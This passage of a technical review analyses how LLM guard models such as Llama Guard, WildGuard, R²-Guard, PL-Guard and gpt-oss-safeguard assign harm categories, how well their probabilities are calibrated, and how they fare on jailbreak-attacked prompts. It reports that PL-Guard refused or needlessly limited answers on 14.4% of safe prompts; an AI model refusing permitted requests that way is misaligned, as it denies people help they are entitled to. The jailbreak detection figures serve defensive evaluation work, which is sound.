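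At each step, the larger and fine-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single label, then shifted it to another label at the next step. A label could have a probability near zero at the first step and near one at the second, so its probability at the first step did not indicate whether it applied.

The second-ranked label also predicted the next label poorly. When the models continued their lists, they wrote a different label next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval, depending on the model, and in 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions. The skipped label was missing from the rest of the list in at least 78% of these cases on SemEval and at least 91% on GoEmotions. The probabilities also did not indicate when a list was about to end, since their distribution was usually similar before the last label and before an intermediate one.

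Ma and colleagues tested whether the later labels were already present inside the model when it wrote the first one. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the labels the model would write from its internal state at the first label. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on GoEmotions, the probes had an F1 of 0.86 for all labels but only 0.44 for labels after the first. On SemEval, where texts often have several labels, F1 fell much less, from 0.84 to 0.76. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models predict labels one at a time, but the SemEval result suggests that this varies with the task.

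These findings explain why the sum over lists is useful. If S3 is unlikely as a first code but almost certain to follow S1, its marginal probability comes mainly from lists in which it is second. But the sum can't correct overconfidence. If the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at every step, one list gets almost all the probability, and every marginal is close to 0 or 1 whether or not the list is right. This is compatible with the large AUROC gains for Llama Guard 3, because even tiny probabilities can rank the unwritten codes correctly.

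Ma and colleagues also looked for better scores than those from the first step. "Max over generations" gives each label the highest probability it reached at any step of one answer, which needs almost no extra computation. In the Llama Guard example, the list ends after S1, so the scores given "unsafe" are 0.6 for S1 and 0.4 for S3, whereas the full sum gives 0.68 and 0.67. "Unary breakdown" uses a separate call for each label, much like Llama Guard's single-category mode. With "binary breakdown", the model judges which label in each pair fits better, and its answers are combined into one score per label.

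They compared these scores with the shares of annotators who chose each label. The distance in the table below is the sum of the differences over all labels, so lower is better. The first five rows are for the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model without fine-tuning.

| Method | GoEmotions, distance | GoEmotions, F1 | Moral values, distance | Moral values, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, relative to "none" | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
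| Written list | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Max over generations | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Unary breakdown | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Binary breakdown | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, written list | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, max over generations | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The first-step scores are the worst overall, as expected from the changing probabilities. Max over generations improves slightly on the written list and takes little extra work. BERT, which scores all the labels in parallel, beats every method based on generated text, including those with a fine-tuned Llama model. A generated list therefore has no obvious advantage in accuracy for a developer with enough labelled data.

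It is uncertain how much of this applies to guard models. Ma and colleagues studied emotions and moral values, where annotators often disagree and there may be no correct answer. Harm categories have written definitions, and Meta trained Llama Guard specifically to produce its lists. But Ma and colleagues also found that the share of answers with several labels roughly follows the share of examples with several labels in the prompt. If training data have a similar effect, a guard model trained on texts with one category each would seldom write a second code.

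### Calibration of the verdict

The model generates "unsafe" before any category code, so an error in the probability of "unsafe" affects the probability of every category. If the correct value in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.7 and the later probabilities were right, the marginal probability of S1 would fall from 0.476 to 0.340, and the probability of both categories from 0.245 to 0.175. Researchers have also measured the calibration of the verdict more thoroughly than that of the rest of the output.

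Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They considered only safe against unsafe, because the models and benchmarks use different categories. From the tokens for the two answers, they computed the model's confidence in its verdict, sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

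$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 20% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor.

By this standard, all nine models did poorly. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average error, at 14.4%, and the three versions of Llama Guard had 28.5%, 22.9% and 16.1%. On replies, MD-Judge, a guard model that judges only replies, had the lowest, at 11.4%. Llama Guard's error on replies did not improve across versions, at 22.7%, 23.2% and 24.0%.

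Llama Guard's confidence was mostly between 90% and 100%. On prompts, it mainly erred by missing harmful ones. On WildGuardTest, version 3 missed 34.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of safe ones. But on replies from HarmBench, it missed 3.7% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 35.3% of safe ones. Because the main type of error depends on the data, the errors are hard to correct with a single adjustment.

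Some errors in judging replies seem to come from the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced each reply with a single space, which can't be harmful, and asked for a verdict on it. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. A developer who checks both the prompt and the reply may therefore get two verdicts with correlated errors, so the second check adds less protection than it appears to.

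#### Jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from automated jailbreak attacks and the replies to them. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 46.2% on the prompts and 20.8% on the replies. The original Llama Guard had errors of 69.3% and 30.8%. All the models that could judge both were more reliable on the replies, perhaps because jailbreaks change the wording of prompts more than that of replies.

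WildGuard was accurate but poorly calibrated on the jailbreak prompts, with an F1 of 92.8 and a calibration error of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly count this as a concern about its reliability, but most of the error must come from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8 means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Underconfidence is less dangerous if the developer simply blocks what the model flags, but it would send many clear cases to human reviewers if low-confidence verdicts go to them.

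#### Corrections after training

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the model itself unchanged. Temperature scaling divides the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 moves both probabilities towards one half without changing which is higher. They fitted it on XSTest, one of the prompt benchmarks. Contextual calibration divides the two probabilities by those that the model gives for an input without content, such as a space. Batch calibration makes a similar adjustment based on the average over many unlabelled texts. For Llama Guard 3, the calibration errors in percent were:

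| Data | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, seven benchmarks | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Replies, four benchmarks | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| Replies to jailbreak prompts | 20.8 | 8.8 | 33.2 | 20.8 |

For most other models too, contextual calibration tends to help with prompts and temperature scaling with replies. However, contextual calibration raised WildGuard's error on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%, and all three methods made MD-Judge worse.

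Contextual calibration can go wrong because of the probabilities the model assigns to a space. Llama Guard 3 gives an empty prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction raises the odds of "unsafe" about tenfold, and a prompt's probability of being unsafe rises from 10% to 51%. This helps with a model that misses many harmful prompts. But an empty prompt with an empty reply has a 98.8% probability of being safe, so the correction raises the odds of "unsafe" about eightyfold. A reply's probability of being unsafe then rises from 2% to 63%, and the system blocks it at a threshold of 0.5.

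Temperature scaling cut the error on jailbreak replies from 20.8% to 8.8% when replies from many chatbots were combined. When Liu and colleagues measured the error separately for ten chatbots, the average fell only from 27.8% to 25.8%. Small samples inflate these averages, since each chatbot had between 33 and 69 replies. Even so, a developer with a single chatbot shouldn't count on an error of 8.8%, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined data.

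Temperature scaling works better when the temperature is fitted on data from the intended use. Fitting it on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuard's dataset reduced Llama Guard 3's error on the matching test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while fitting it on XSTest reduced the error only to 20.4%. On replies, the error fell from 11.1% to 8.6% with the WildGuard examples but rose to 13.0% with XSTest.

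#### Newer measurements

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six general language models on the same texts. The guard models were tested on six benchmarks, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
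| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

The calibration error for Llama Guard 3 is close to the 16.1% that Liu and colleagues found on prompts. WildGuard and Aegis appear better calibrated, but the training data of each overlap with one benchmark. Temperature scaling worked much better on the general models than in the earlier study, reducing their error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so the two sets matched. Temperature scaling was not applied to the guard models, so it is unclear whether they would benefit as much.

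The Llama Guard 4 model card on NVIDIA's site gives results from Meta's own tests but no calibration error. The model detected 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. These figures also measure only the accuracy of the verdict, not of the category codes.

Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts have a further problem, because calibration depends on how common harm is. At Llama Guard 3's error rates in Hu's test, 93% of flagged texts and 27% of passed texts on such a benchmark are harmful. If only 5% of a chatbot's traffic were harmful, the same error rates would make those figures 42% and 2%. A stated confidence of 93% in both verdicts would then be far too high for "unsafe" and too low for "safe". A developer therefore has to calibrate on a sample with a realistic share of harmful texts.

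## R²-Guard: a graph of logical rules over the categories

R²-Guard uses rules written by its designers, whereas Llama Guard learns from examples which categories go together. Kang and Li built R²-Guard in 2024 because they thought existing guard models treated harm categories as independent and overlooked relationships such as the one between "self-harm" and "self-harm/instructions". They believed this made the models poor at detecting rare harms and vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also criticised the need to retrain a model whenever its categories change.

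The criticism is only partly fair, because both models can use information about one category when judging another. OpenAI's model uses one network for all its categories, so what it learns about one harm can help with another, and Llama Guard generates each category code based partly on the earlier ones. But neither model lets a developer specify that instructions for self-harm always count as self-harm and enforce that rule in the verdict.

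### How scores and rules combine

R²-Guard takes a score for each category from existing evaluators, plus an initial score for "unsafe". It then applies two kinds of rules. Direct rules lead from a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules connect categories, such as "self-harm/instructions implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight, and together they form a Markov logic network, a model that makes a combination of yes-or-no values more probable the more rules it satisfies. For a text $x$ and a combination $\mu$ of $n$ values, the unnormalised weight is

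$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \times \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies } R_j]\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the score for variable $i$ and $w_j$ is the weight of rule $R_j$. The probability of "unsafe" is the total weight of the combinations in which it is yes, divided by the total weight of all combinations:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{\mu:\,\text{unsafe}=1} F(\mu \mid x)}{\sum_{\mu} F(\mu \mid x)}$$

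The first factor of $F$ is the probability of the combination if all the variables are independent. R²-Guard therefore starts from the independence assumption that Kang and Li criticise, and all the dependence comes from the rules.

Suppose A is "self-harm/instructions" with a score of 0.6 and B is "self-harm" with a score of 0.4. These scores contradict each other, because A can't be more probable than B. The rule "A implies B" has a weight of 2, so it multiplies every combination by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ except "A but not B", which breaks the rule.

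| A | B | Product of scores | Rule | Probability after inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.24 | satisfied | 0.35 |
| yes | no | 0.36 | broken | 0.07 |
| no | yes | 0.16 | satisfied | 0.23 |
| no | no | 0.24 | satisfied | 0.35 |

The probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.42 and that of B rises from 0.4 to 0.58, which removes the contradiction. The two labels now have a correlation of about 0.43. The chance that at least one applies falls from 0.76 to 0.65, because the rule reduces the weight of a combination that includes a harm.

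Inference with the rule can also turn calibrated scores into uncalibrated ones. If A has a true probability of 0.4 and B of 0.6, the scores need no correction, since A can be a special case of B. But the product still gives "A but not B" a probability of 0.16, and removing most of it lowers A to 0.30 and raises B to 0.70.

### What the probability of "unsafe" means

If there are only direct rules, the formula simplifies. With an initial score $u$ for "unsafe", the odds after inference are

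$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)}{1-P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)} = \frac{u}{1-u}\prod_i \frac{1}{1-p_i(1-e^{-w_i})}$$

With positive weights, every factor in the product is at least 1, so the rules can raise the initial score but never lower it. Adding indirect rules doesn't change this. In Kang and Li's example, a woman wants to hurt herself after a drunken night. The initial score rises from 0.48 to 0.63, above a threshold of 0.5.

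R²-Guard's result isn't the probability that at least one category applies, because its rules run only from the categories to "unsafe", so a text can be "unsafe" without violating any category. If 14 independent labels each have a probability of 0.05, the chance of at least one harm is 51%. If the initial score for "unsafe" is also 0.05 and each direct rule has a weight of 5.57, the average that Kang and Li report, R²-Guard's answer is 10%. It is lower because the low initial score counts as separate evidence that none of the categories applies. The 10% may be right for some texts, but it comes from how the graph is built, not from anything known about the 14 harms.

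The rules are also the same for every text, so two texts with the same scores get the same joint probabilities. "You know where the bridge is" violated either both the harassment and self-harm policies or neither, while "One of us won't be here tomorrow" violated exactly one. Both texts scored 0.5 on each policy. With an initial score of 0.5 and the same rule weight, R²-Guard gives both texts an 80% chance of being unsafe, although the correct values are 50% for the first and 100% for the second.

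*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) examines this limit more closely in neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to logical programs. In one experiment, a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, but is trained only on whether they differ. A network that swaps 0 and 1 fits these data perfectly. When the digits differ, the data can't distinguish "0, 1" from "1, 0", so the network should give each a probability of 50%. Independent outputs can't express this split, because a probability of 50% for each digit puts 25% on each of the four pairs. With independent outputs, 11 of 20 training runs settled on the swapped reading with high confidence. A network with one output for each pair learned the even split, given a suitable training loss.

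Extra variables could overcome the limit. For example, one variable could record whether a text is sincere, and the harms could be treated as independent given its value. R²-Guard's rules also represent dependencies between harms, but only those its designers wrote down.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that earlier criticism of the independence assumption didn't reflect typical systems, and van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem they used contained no misleading solutions of this kind. Both sides agree that independent outputs can express the right answer when the input determines every label, which for safety evaluators means clear texts. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that training independent outputs through logical rules pushes them towards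 overconfidence. The proof doesn't apply directly to R²-Guard, which trains only the rule weights and leaves the category models unchanged.

### The 52 rules

The version that Kang and Li presented at ICLR 2025 has 35 direct and 17 indirect rules. The 35 categories come from four evaluators: OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard, Google's Perspective and NVIDIA's Aegis. No indirect rule connects categories from different evaluators, so "self-harm" is three separate variables, one each for OpenAI's model, Llama Guard and Aegis.

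This is a problem if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose the initial score for "unsafe" is 0.4 and one evaluator scores a text 0.4 for self-harm. With a weight of 5.57, the direct rule raises "unsafe" to 0.53. If two more evaluators give the same score, it rises to 0.75. That increase is reasonable if their errors are independent, but if all three misread the same slang, the second and third scores add no information and "unsafe" should have stayed at 0.53.

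Some of the indirect rules are definitions, such as "sexual/minors implies sexual", but others are closer to guesses. One rule is that "self-harm/intent" excludes "self-harm/instructions", yet someone could announce a plan to hurt themselves and describe the method in the same post. If both scores are 0.9, this rule alone, with a weight of 5.57, lowers each to 0.48 and the chance of both to under 2%. The chance of at least one is still about 95%, so the overall verdict is still unsafe, but the category scores would mislead a moderator who relies on them.

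### Cost and clustering

With 35 categories and "unsafe", there are $2^{36}$ combinations, or about 69 billion, and each new category doubles the number. Kang and Li therefore also use a probabilistic circuit, a tree-shaped model that builds up a probability in layers. They link the categories by the indirect rules and split the resulting network into clusters with few links between them. R²-Guard runs the calculation within the first cluster, passes the updated probability of "unsafe" to the second, and so on. The number of combinations to evaluate is the sum of the clusters' combinations instead of their product.

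If no rule crosses a cluster boundary, this gives exactly the same answer as the full calculation, because the clusters affect each other only through "unsafe". The published rules are sparse enough to meet that condition. They divide the 35 categories into 19 groups of at most four, with only 168 combinations in total across the groups.

In the first version of the paper, the full calculation took 0.112 seconds per text and the clustered one took 0.006, with the same average accuracy. Both are short compared with the 1.34 seconds Llama Guard took to produce its scores. Running several evaluators takes most of the time.

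### Learning the weights

Kang and Li offer two ways to set the weights. "Real learning" runs the category models on annotated texts and adjusts the weights until the probability of "unsafe" fits the annotations. "Pseudo-learning" needs no texts:

1. Draw a random score between 0 and 1 for each category.
2. Discard the draw if it violates an implication, for example with "self-harm/instructions" above 0.5 and "self-harm" below.
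3. Label the draw unsafe if its highest score exceeds 0.5, and safe otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights to predict these labels.

Step 3 is the maximum rule, so pseudo-learning trains the graph to reproduce the method it is meant to improve on. Apart from the discarded draws, the data contain no information about which harms occur together, so any improvement over the maximum rule must come mainly from the logical rules.

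The conference version supports this. On OpenAI's moderation set, Kang and Li gave every rule the same fixed weight and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It was 0.897 with a weight of 3, 0.922 with 5 and 0.931 with 10, compared with 0.927 for pseudo-learning. Weights of 100 and 1,000 did about as well, so the exact weight hardly matters once it is large enough.

After real learning on BeaverTails, the weights for five categories had a correlation of 0.80 with the correlations between those categories. Kang and Li take this as evidence that the graph captures relations between harms. It suggests that the weights aren't arbitrary, but equal weights can rank texts just as well. Correlation is also a poor guide to how strict a rule should be. If one label is much rarer than another, their correlation is low even when the first never occurs without the second. Correlations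 across a dataset also include everything that the separate scores already explain.

### Ranking compared with the maximum

In the first version, R²-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.869 on six datasets, against 0.816 for the maximum of the same category scores. Kang and Li concluded that modelling the interactions between categories matters. But the gain could also come from R²-Guard adding up evidence from many categories, since the maximum uses only one.

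The conference version separates these differences by adding the two kinds of rules in turn. Kang and Li report these AUPRC values:

| Dataset | Maximum score | Direct rules only | Indirect rules only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.275 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.414 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.429 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.391 | 0.933 |
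| BeaverTails | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.572 | 0.825 |
| TwinSafety | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.534 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.436 | 0.882 |

Direct rules alone add only 0.008. If the initial score for "unsafe" is the same for every text and the weights are high, these rules rank texts almost exactly as the independence formula does, so this column roughly compares that formula with taking the maximum. The rules between categories add another 0.041, and this gain, which appears on all six datasets, is the best evidence for Kang and Li's claim.

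Almost half of this gain comes from TwinSafety, a benchmark that Kang and Li built from pairs of similar safe and unsafe texts. Without TwinSafety, the indirect rules add 0.026. The maximum is also an especially weak baseline on TwinSafety, since Aegis alone scores 0.773 and R²-Guard only 0.780. Taking the highest of many scores includes the false alarms of the worst evaluator.

Differences in scale between the evaluators can't explain the whole gain. R²-Guard reached 0.907 using only OpenAI's scores, compared with 0.870 for the maximum of those scores. The gain was only 0.010 with Perspective's scores alone.

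The indirect rules may help by correcting noisy scores rather than by capturing label dependence. A high score for "self-harm/instructions" next to a low one for "self-harm" is probably a mistake, and the rule reduces its influence. A classifier chain similarly made up for a weak linear classifier in the OR, AND and XOR problem. A better category model would then need less of this help. One could test this by fitting an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression, to the 35 scores without any rules, but neither version of the paper includes such a baseline. The conference version adds Logic Tensor Networks, which score 0.835, but they also use logical rules, approximated with arithmetic, so they don't provide this comparison.

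The table's column for indirect rules only is also puzzling. These rules don't connect the categories to "unsafe", so the formula returns the initial score unchanged. On OpenAI's moderation set, the result was 0.275, no better than a random ranking. Setting every rule's weight to zero should also return the initial score, but Kang and Li report 0.854 for that case on the same dataset. Either the initial scores differed between the two tests or one of the figures is wrong, so readers can't tell how much of R²-Guard's performance comes from a good initial score.

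AUPRC measures only ranking, and neither version reports calibration, so a developer can sort texts by R²-Guard's output but can't yet treat it as a probability.

### Detection under attack

Kang and Li also tested harmful prompts from AdvBench with jailbreak attacks applied. At a threshold of 0.5, R²-Guard detected 98.7% of them on average, and the maximum detected 74.7%. The average covers five sets of adversarial strings from GCG, an attack that appends text to the prompt, and one attack from AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm.

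AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so this test can't measure false alarms. Because the rules can only raise the "unsafe" score, R²-Guard flags at least as many texts as the initial score would at the same threshold. Before any attack, it detected 100% of the prompts, against 88.3% for the maximum. Part of its advantage may therefore come from being stricter. A fair comparison would give both methods the same false alarm rate on harmless prompts.

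The conference version added Aegis to the evaluators but left the maximum's result at 74.7%. Kang and Li report that Aegis alone detected 83.3%, and a maximum that includes its scores can't flag fewer texts than that, so the 74.7% seems to date from the first version. With Aegis included, R²-Guard's lead over the maximum would be at most about 15 points instead of 24.

The advantage was also smaller against attacks in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt. R²-Guard detected 58.1% of prompts from PAIR and 37.5% from TAP, compared with 55.7% and 27.8% for the maximum. Kang and Li point out that such rewriting can make a prompt less harmful, for instance by turning a gun into a water gun, so some of the undetected prompts may not be harmful enough to flag.

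### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later guard models do not seem to have adopted a graph over harm categories. The model in *RSafe* (2025) reasons in text and returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and the model in *GSPR* (2025) adds a single category to that verdict. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses logical rules, but applies them to features inside a language model. It first converts each feature to yes or no with a threshold, which discards the uncertainty that R²-Guard was designed to keep.

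Kang and Li later worked on AI agents, which carry out actions such as buying a product or deleting data. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) use GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents, then group the rules by action and weight them in a Markov logic network. Before an agent acts, their system checks the relevant facts and sets each to true or false. They report that it found 90.1% of rule violations with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

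Chen and colleagues warn that the absolute probabilities from such a network are usually unstable, and that applying a threshold to them may cause many false alarms. Their system instead allows an action if the probability with the action exceeds the probability without it by at least $\epsilon$. If the two probabilities add up to 1, this is equivalent to a threshold of $(1+\epsilon)/2$ on the first. But the warning still matters for R²-Guard, because its detection rates depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

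*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) raises a different objection to ShieldAgent and similar systems. These systems rely on language models to find and apply the rules, so they can make violations less likely but can't guarantee that none will occur.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to R²-Guard's approach. A language model estimates the probabilities of facts such as "the request is harmful" and "the response refuses", and ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, combines them. For example, multiplying the probability of a refusal (0.867) by that of a benign context (0.621) gives a 54% chance that the chatbot wrongly refused.

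PL-Guard bases its final decision on the strongest single rule, returning to the maximum that R²-Guard was meant to improve on. Chatterji and colleagues chose this because many weak rules could otherwise add up to a high total. For example, eight rules at 10% each, treated as independent, give a 57% chance that at least one applies. That figure would be right if the probabilities were calibrated and the risks were separate. But Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are uncalibrated, and detailed rules often describe the same risk in different words.

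The test used XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, and another language model graded the final replies. PL-Guard gave harmful help on one unsafe prompt (0.5%), compared with 12 (6.0%) for an LLM judge. But it also refused or needlessly limited its answer on 14.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Each system was tested at only one threshold, so these differences could come from strictness rather than the quality of the reasoning.

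PL-Guard's one failure on the unsafe prompts involved a request for another person's official record. The language model gave "harmful request" a probability of only 0.060 and "harmful response" 0.107, so the rules gave a 0.6% chance of harmful help. The label is debatable, because the reply only directed the user to the relevant government office. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about authorisation and other people's records, which the existing rules could not take into account.

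## gpt-oss-safeguard: several written policies in one prompt

OpenAI released the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. It takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a classification. To fix a failure like PL-Guard's, a developer would add a paragraph to the prompt, whereas PL-Guard's designers would have to add facts and rules to a logic program.

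OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy itself. It learns the boundary from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so a new policy requires retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy at run time, so the set of judgements can change with each call. For example, a gaming forum can check for cheating today and add harassment tomorrow. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with the fixed categories of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. Those models also read definitions from the prompt, so the difference is partly one of degree, but their training centred on particular lists of harms.

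The developer also chooses the output format. One format suggested in the guide has a yes-or-no field and a field for a single policy category, and the guide advises developers to define which violation is dominant when there are several. For the message to the classmate, this format would return harassment or self-harm, but not both. A developer who needs both has to ask for a separate answer on each policy. Even then, the output is one combination of labels without a probability. Another suggested format includes a confidence level such as "high", which can't be used in the formulas for joint risk. Running the model many times and counting the combinations would give a rough joint distribution, but OpenAI warns that even a single run can take more time and computation than other classifiers.

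### OpenAI's test with several policies

OpenAI tested the model on internal data with several policies in each prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels on all the policies, so the score is an exact match. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
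| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking (a much larger general model) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safety training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the safety training | 32.1% |

The safety training added 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. OpenAI finds it especially surprising that both beat gpt-5-thinking, but the smaller model leads by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't state how many texts or policies the test included, or how many of the texts violated a policy.

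Without the number of policies, a score of 46.3% is hard to interpret. The limits for an "all" verdict apply to correct answers too, so a model that judges each of $K$ policies with accuracy $a$ has an exact match $E$ in this range:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-K(1-a)\big) \;\le\; E \;\le\; a$$

Independent errors give $E = a^K$. Solving these relations for $a$ gives the accuracy per policy that would produce the reported 46.3%:

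| Number of policies | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 46.3% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 46.3% | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 46.3% | 96.2% | 97.3% |

With five policies, the score is consistent with a model that is wrong more often than right on each policy, and also with one that is right nearly nine times out of ten. Differences between models are equally hard to interpret. Safety Reasoner leads the 120b model by 5.9 points, but if there are five policies and errors are independent, that is a lead of only about two points per policy.

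A combined verdict is correct whenever all its labels are correct, so an "any" verdict based on the 120b model's answers would be correct for at least 46.3% of the test texts. It could be correct for nearly all of them, since it would still block a harmful text if the model chose the wrong harm.

Models can even rank differently on the two measures. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested guard models on 1,000 examples, mostly records of what AI agents did, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Jev, a model that returns a separate probability for each rule, correctly judged whether there was any violation in 82.4% of cases, compared with 72.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Gemini named exactly the right set of rules in 61.0% of cases and Jev in only 57.6%. Jev found 75% of the violated rules, but 60% of the rules it named had not been violated. These extra rules spoil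 the exact match without changing the verdict on a text that violates some other rule. (Gemini also gave 103 invalid answers, which counted as errors, but leaving them out doesn't change either ranking.)

The number of rules also doesn't predict difficulty well. The 8-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues trained had an exact match score of 77.1% overall and 77.2% on policies with 51 to 100 rules. If it had judged each rule independently with 99% accuracy, it would have scored at most 60% on those long policies. Most rules in a long policy are probably irrelevant to the case, so the model rarely gets them wrong.

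Errors in the reference labels lower exact match too. If 3% of the labels for each of five policies were wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would score only 86%.

### One prompt or one call per rule

OpenAI's user guide says that gpt-oss-safeguard can evaluate several policies in one prompt, but that additional policies cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". It gives no figures and recommends that developers try adding and removing policies. It also suggests compressing each policy to 300–600 tokens. In early tests, the best policy length was 400–600 tokens, though the model still gave reasonable output at about 10,000.

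Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured the difference on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest has 16 independent rules on average, of which the conversation violates 5.5. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has 33 rules in an invented terminology. Zhang and colleagues either gave the model the whole policy and asked for all the violated rules, or asked about one rule per call and combined the answers. Exact match was as follows:

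| Model | Independent rules: whole policy | Independent rules: one per call | With exceptions: whole policy | With exceptions: one per call | Invented terms: whole policy | Invented terms: one per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% | 2.3% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% | 35.3% | 51.5% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

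The independent rules allow the cleanest comparison. Separate calls help the 120b model by 7.9 points, barely help the 20b model, and lower the score of GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model. A shared prompt is therefore not always worse, perhaps because a strong model can compare neighbouring rules and see which one fits best. (GPT-5.5 also refused more often when given the whole policy, and the scores leave out refusals, so its two figures don't cover quite the same cases.)

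The gains on policies with exceptions, including the jump from 2.0% to 42.3%, don't measure interference alone. In the calls with a single rule, Zhang and colleagues also supplied the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, so the model no longer had to work out which exception applied to which rule.

Zhang and colleagues also report how many rules the models got wrong, so we can check how far the errors coincide. Given the whole policy of independent rules, the 120b model was wrong on 18.0% of the rules that were violated or that it named. This works out at 1.0 to 1.2 wrong rules per conversation, or 92–94% accuracy per rule. Independent errors at that rate would give an exact match of at most 36%, slightly below the actual 38.6%, so the errors cluster only a little. With separate calls, accuracy per rule rises to about 95%. This gain of roughly two points per rule raises exact match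 by eight points, which fits the guide's description of the loss as small but meaningful.

The reference labels come from majority votes among three language models. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed. But each policy has 16 rules, so even a few wrong labels could noticeably lower every exact-match score.

### Policy order and SafeWatch

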